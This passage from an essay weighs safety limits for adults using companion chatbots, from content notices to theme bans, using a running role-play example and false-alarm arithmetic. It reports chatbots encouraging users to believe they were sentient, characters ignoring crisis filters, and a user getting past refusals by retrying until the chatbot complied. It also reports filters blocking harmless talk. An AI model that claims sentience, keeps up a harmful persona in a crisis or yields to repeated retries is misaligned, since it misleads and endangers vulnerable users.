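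Age still has practical advantages. A company can check it before anything goes wrong, without the user having to reveal a diagnosis. Age is also some guide to judgement under pressure, though a single cutoff at eighteen is crude because it treats a twelve-year-old and a seventeen-year-old alike. An early version of Adam's Law, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have had companies assess risks separately for each age group and stage of development. A company that did so could give a twelve-year-old guided stories, let Nell fight the mafia boss with the chatbot's memory limited and romance turned off, and relax those settings as she got older. It would still need to respond to what she wrote, because she could be in more danger at nineteen, after a bad first term at university, than she was at fifteen.

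## Which limits could work, and what would each cost?

Ruth's ordinary evenings with Victor may be her own business, but she could still need help on a bad one. Companies, lawmakers and researchers have tried or proposed seven main kinds of limit on what adults do with companion chatbots. The table lists them roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Limit | What triggers it | What happens next | Who bears the cost |
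|---|---|---|---|
| Content notice | Opening a character | A short warning, then the story | Everyone, for a few seconds |
| Reminder that the character isn't human | The clock | A line of text appears | Perhaps isolated users most of all |
| Limit the user sets | A time or subject the user chose earlier | The app stops or changes the subject | The user, who can cancel it with notice |
| Breaking character | Signs that distress is real | The chatbot pauses the scene and asks | People whose fiction resembles distress |
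| Crisis referral | Talk of suicide or self-harm | A crisis line's number appears | The same people, more lightly |
| Restricting kinds of character | The character's type | The app hides or deletes the character | Everyone who likes that type, and its creators |
| Banning themes | A forbidden subject | The chatbot refuses or cuts the reply short | Everyone who plays or writes dark fiction |

### Notices before the story starts

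A notice on Victor's page could warn new users that he will insult them and can't be relied on in a crisis, so they can make a better-informed choice about starting the story. Ruth would learn from it only on her first night.

A notice is unlikely to spare people distress. Victoria Bridgland and colleagues (2023) pooled twelve studies of warnings placed before distressing material. The warnings made people more anxious beforehand, and the material upset them as much as it did without a warning. The warnings didn't reliably put people off, and sometimes made them more likely to look. A notice based on a character's description would also miss anything the chatbot adds later.

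Notices have the advantage of not changing the conversation itself. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed preferred the fixed banners on Google's Gemini, which gave legal and medical caveats without changing the chatbot's tone.

### Reminders that the character is not human

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires companies to tell users of an AI companion that they are not communicating with a human. A company must show this notice at the start of a conversation, though it need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Ruth plays for two hours at most, so she would see it once a night, about 365 times a year.

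The public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo think such reminders could do harm, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know their companion is software and become attached anyway, contrary to lawmakers' assumption that people grow attached because they forget this. Some confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes people feel closer. Reminding them that it is software might therefore strengthen their attachment.

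Reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person might also hurt them. Laestadius points out that someone who already feels isolated may feel even more alone when told that their one source of support isn't human. The two researchers warn that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They expect less harm when the conversation is less emotional, which is a problem for a law that requires reminders at fixed intervals regardless of how emotional the conversation is.

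Their paper is an opinion piece, and no trial appears to have compared companion users who get reminders with users who don't. The first half of the argument is stronger, because Ruth can't learn from a notice what she already knows. We can only guess whether it would hurt her. According to Michigan State University (2026), the researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how companies should word them.

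Some users do need to be told that a character isn't alive. Two of the people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied came to believe that one was, after the chatbot had encouraged the idea. For them, a daily line of small print would have to outweigh hours of dialogue suggesting the opposite. Training the model not to claim sentience outside the story would probably help them more, and it wouldn't interrupt other users.

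### Limits the user sets

Besides ruling out Victor after midnight, Ruth could put subjects off limits, such as her real mother or her weight. A cooling-off period would delay any loosening of these rules until the next day.

The best evidence for limits that users set themselves comes from smartphones. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, some of whom could set daily time limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Over twelve weeks, this group used social media and similar apps about 16 per cent less than people without the option, although nobody paid them to set a limit.

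Results from online gambling are less encouraging. Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which of more than 4,000 online gamblers in Finland would see a prompt to set a deposit limit. Those who saw it were more likely to set a limit, but they lost about as much money as those who didn't see it. Perhaps limits work mainly for people who already want to cut down. Neither experiment involved chatbots, and spending less time with Victor wouldn't necessarily make Ruth happier.

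This kind of limit restricts only the users who ask for it, so it doesn't help anyone who never sets one. A company could offer limits more prominently to people likely to want them. Deng and colleagues suggest letting users pick their reasons for coming when they sign up, which would help the company identify those people without a diagnosis or a psychological profile. The company would also have to stop Victor from begging Ruth to lift her rule.

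### Breaking character to ask

If Ruth seems to be talking about herself, the chatbot can stop speaking as Victor and ask whether she is still role-playing. If she says yes, it resumes the scene. If she says no, it stays out of character and keeps talking to her directly.

No published trial appears to have tested this with people during a role-play. The indirect evidence is that general assistants, which weren't playing a character, did far better than companion characters in Liao and colleagues' simulated crises.

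An interruption can upset people, as it did the user who felt punished by a sudden change of tone. Eom and colleagues suggest giving users a way to appeal disruptive safety interventions. A company could also tell users in advance what an interruption will look like and why it happens.

The chatbot could also refuse while staying in character. On the site that Deng and colleagues built, characters turned down sexual requests with jokes or deflection, but users' moods still sometimes dropped. Staying in character would be a poor choice in a crisis, when Ruth needs to know that the concern is not part of Victor's role.

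### How many alarms would be right?

Before it can ask, the software has to notice something. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of a million users are in danger, and that a detector catches 85 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Then

correct alarms = 5,000 × 0.85 = 4,250

false alarms = 995,000 × 0.05 = 49,750

share of alarms that are correct = 4,250 / 54,000 ≈ 8%.

The detector also misses 750 people. When fewer people are in danger, an even smaller share of its alarms is correct. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has roughly estimated that 1.2 million of about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users (0.15 per cent) might show suicidal tendencies or emotional dependence. At that rate, only about 2.5 per cent of the detector's alarms would be correct.

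An alarm that is right 8 per cent of the time can still justify a question, because the answer supplies new information. Suppose 80 per cent of the flagged users who are in danger give a worrying answer, and 5 per cent of the others do so too, as a joke or by staying in the story. That leaves 3,400 people in danger and about 2,490 who aren't, so

share in danger after the question = 3,400 / 5,890 ≈ 58%.

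After one question, the chatbot has gone from probably wrong to probably right, so it has good reason to keep the scene on hold. The 80 per cent may be optimistic, since people in danger often deny it. If the user answers calmly, the chatbot should therefore resume the scene but keep watching for later signs of danger.

A week's lockout on the first alarm would shut out 49,750 people for nothing. It would also cut off the 4,250 who are in danger from something they may depend on, without finding out anything about them. And the errors accumulate. If the detector checked everyone weekly and its mistakes were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a healthy user at least once in a year would be

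1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup> ≈ 93%.

The mistakes would repeatedly affect the same people, those who enjoy dark stories. Ruth could put up with an occasional question, but she would probably leave an app that kept locking her out.

### One message or the whole conversation

A detector that judges each message separately has many chances to make a mistake over a long evening. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, a user who types 200 harmless messages has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

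The rest of the conversation can help to correct this. Before any alarm, the odds that a user in the example is in danger are 1 to 199. People in danger are 17 times as likely as others to set off the detector (85 per cent against 5), so an alarm raises the odds to 17 to 199. Suppose Ruth has also stopped using the wife's name, which we'll say is four times as common among people in danger, and has mentioned real events from her day, which is three times as common. If these signs are independent,

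odds = 17 × 4 × 3 to 199 = 204 to 199,

or about an even chance. Context can also lower the odds. If she has typed the same line in a dozen earlier scenes and played on happily each time, the alarm means much less. The multipliers are invented and real signs overlap, but the same message could reasonably lead to different responses on different nights.

Deng and colleagues want services to track when flagged content starts and stops within a session, how long it lasts, and whether self-harm keeps coming up. They would give self-harm more weight than ordinary violence, which makes sense because their healthiest participants had the most violent chats. They also propose offering support as the user leaves or just afterwards, which could help someone who closes the app at the worst point in a story.

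Nobody has shown that these patterns identify the people who later get worse. Tracking the patterns also requires the company to keep and analyse weeks of very private writing. Deng and colleagues recognise this danger and advise against lasting psychological profiles. A company could reduce the intrusion by analysing only the current session and a short history.

### Crisis referral

A referral shows the user a crisis line's number when they mention suicide or self-harm. The number can appear without stopping the story, so a false alarm does little harm.

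But many people won't use the number. Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues (2019) studied users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts software had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only about 22 per cent said they were very likely to use the services offered, and many said they just wanted to chat. The researchers randomly assigned some users to a short automated exchange about what was holding them back. Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, people assigned to the exchange were 23 per cent more likely to have used a crisis service. Fewer than half answered, and the study didn't measure whether anyone was safer. Still, it suggests that more people will use a crisis service if a short conversation follows the number.

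A referral also doesn't change what the character says next. In one of Liao and colleagues' simulated crises, the character carried on as before even after a filter had intervened. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps. More than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. If Ruth has said that she herself wants to die, the app should both show her the number and stop Victor.

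### Restricting characters and banning themes

A company could remove abusive-husband characters from its app, but the evidence for doing so is weak because a character's type doesn't predict danger well. In the simulated crises, a best-friend character did almost as badly as a bully.

Deng and colleagues propose a milder limit, in which the app would recommend fewer high-risk characters and more mentors and supportive friends to users who show signs that they may be vulnerable. Ruth would lose little, since she already knows where to find Victor. But the researchers also want closer monitoring of people who prefer antagonists or romantic partners, and the mood changes they base this on are too small and uncertain to justify it. Deleting Victor would be much more drastic than not recommending him, and Ruth might grieve for him as Replika's users did when the company removed erotic role-play.

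A ban on themes goes further because it applies to every character. It would stop scenes that upset some people, but also thrillers, a novelist's draft and stories about surviving a suicidal crisis. Subject filters also catch things nobody meant to forbid. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed had triggered such a filter by discussing female sexual health.

Determined users often get past such bans. Another interviewee described pressing the retry button after each refusal until the chatbot complied on the fifth attempt, and said that it resisted less from then on. So a theme ban mostly restricts people who stop after the first refusal. A third interviewee accepted intervention over suicide or paedophilia but objected to guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". These interviewees were committed users, and someone who had left after a bad experience might want stricter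 rules.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models about adults

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. If an adult wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Role-play the user has set up doesn't count as lying, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude should direct people to emergency help when a life is at risk, regardless of instructions from the business using it.

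In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier in its own app that looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, the app shows a banner saying where to get support. Because the banner appears in both cases, the app doesn't have to judge whether the user is really suicidal. A novelist writing about suicide may see a banner they don't need, but they can keep writing.

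OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how models behave. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the headings of an earlier version, which required models to avoid encouraging self-harm, to support users who want to discuss their mental health, and to allow gore and erotica only in suitable contexts. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI's chief executive likewise said adults could get help with fiction about suicide.

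Both companies therefore allow a story like Ruth's while treating real danger differently. But their rules apply to her only if her app runs on one of their models, and even then a persona can change how the model behaves. The characters on Deng and colleagues' site, for example, ran on an OpenAI model and rarely refused violence.

Deng and colleagues criticize developers for testing their models mostly as helpful assistants and seldom as villains or lovers. They propose that the developer test the model across many personalities and disclose where it fails, and that the companion app test the characters, memory settings and instructions it actually uses. Automated tests could cover far more characters than people could check by hand. Users would lose nothing, and the tests might find a harmful character, such as a therapist that mocks its patients, before any user encounters it.

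### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. For users of any age, a company must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, publish details of it, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The company must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required reminders every three hours for everyone, but the final law requires them only for users the company knows are minors.

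New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires a referral and reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It covers only systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It might not cover a version of Victor that never asked Ruth how she felt.

Neither law explicitly requires the role-play to stop after the referral appears, so a company might technically comply while Victor kept sneering. California's SB 243 also has no exception for fiction, so a cautious company might go too far and remove every scene of self-harm.

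From July 2027, companies must report to California how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That number will be hard to interpret. The detector in the example would produce 54,000 referrals for 4,250 people in danger, and a more sensitive one would produce more even if the users were the same. Companies must also measure suicidal thoughts by "evidence-based methods", but the law doesn't specify which, as the Daily Journal points out.

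Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Only the attorney general can bring a case under New York's law, and penalties can reach $15,000 a day. When the law took effect, Attorney General Letitia James said she wouldn't hesitate to act (WSHU, 2025).

As of early December 2026, no case under either law appears to be public. States have relied on older consumer-protection law instead. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character.AI as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October and are asking courts to order changes to ChatGPT.

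A second New York law, meant to protect minors, will also affect adults from 1 January 2027. New York State Legislature's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lets companies offer features such as simulated relationships only to users they have verified as adults. If Ruth lived in New York, she would have to pass that check to keep Victor, but the company would have to offer at least one method that either keeps her anonymous or doesn't require government ID.

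### Ranking the limits

A soft paternalist can judge each limit by two questions. Does it interfere only where there is reason to doubt that the choice is informed, competent and free? And does it end once the doubt is settled? Judged this way, the seven rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. **Limits the user sets.** Ruth makes the rule herself, and she can cancel it after a delay.
2. **Breaking character to ask.** This is the bystander stopping Mill's man at the bridge to find out whether he knows it is unsafe. It fits as long as the scene resumes after a reassuring answer.
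3. **Crisis referral.** It offers help when there are signs of danger and leaves the decision to her, but it does nothing to find out whether she is able to decide.
4. **Content notices.** They go to everyone, but a newcomer really does lack the information.
5. **Repeated reminders.** They also go to everyone, and mostly tell people what they already know.
6. **Restricting kinds of character.** Removing Victor overrules every user who wants him, however clearly they have thought about it. Leaving him out of recommendations is much easier to defend.
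7. **Banning themes.** This has the same fault and affects far more stories.

This list ranks the limits by how well each respects a user's own decisions, not by how many people it would help. If Ruth has never set a limit and one night tells Victor that she, not his wife, wants to die, the first limit on the list wouldn't help her. The chatbot would have to stop and ask, even though asking will sometimes interrupt her when nothing is wrong.
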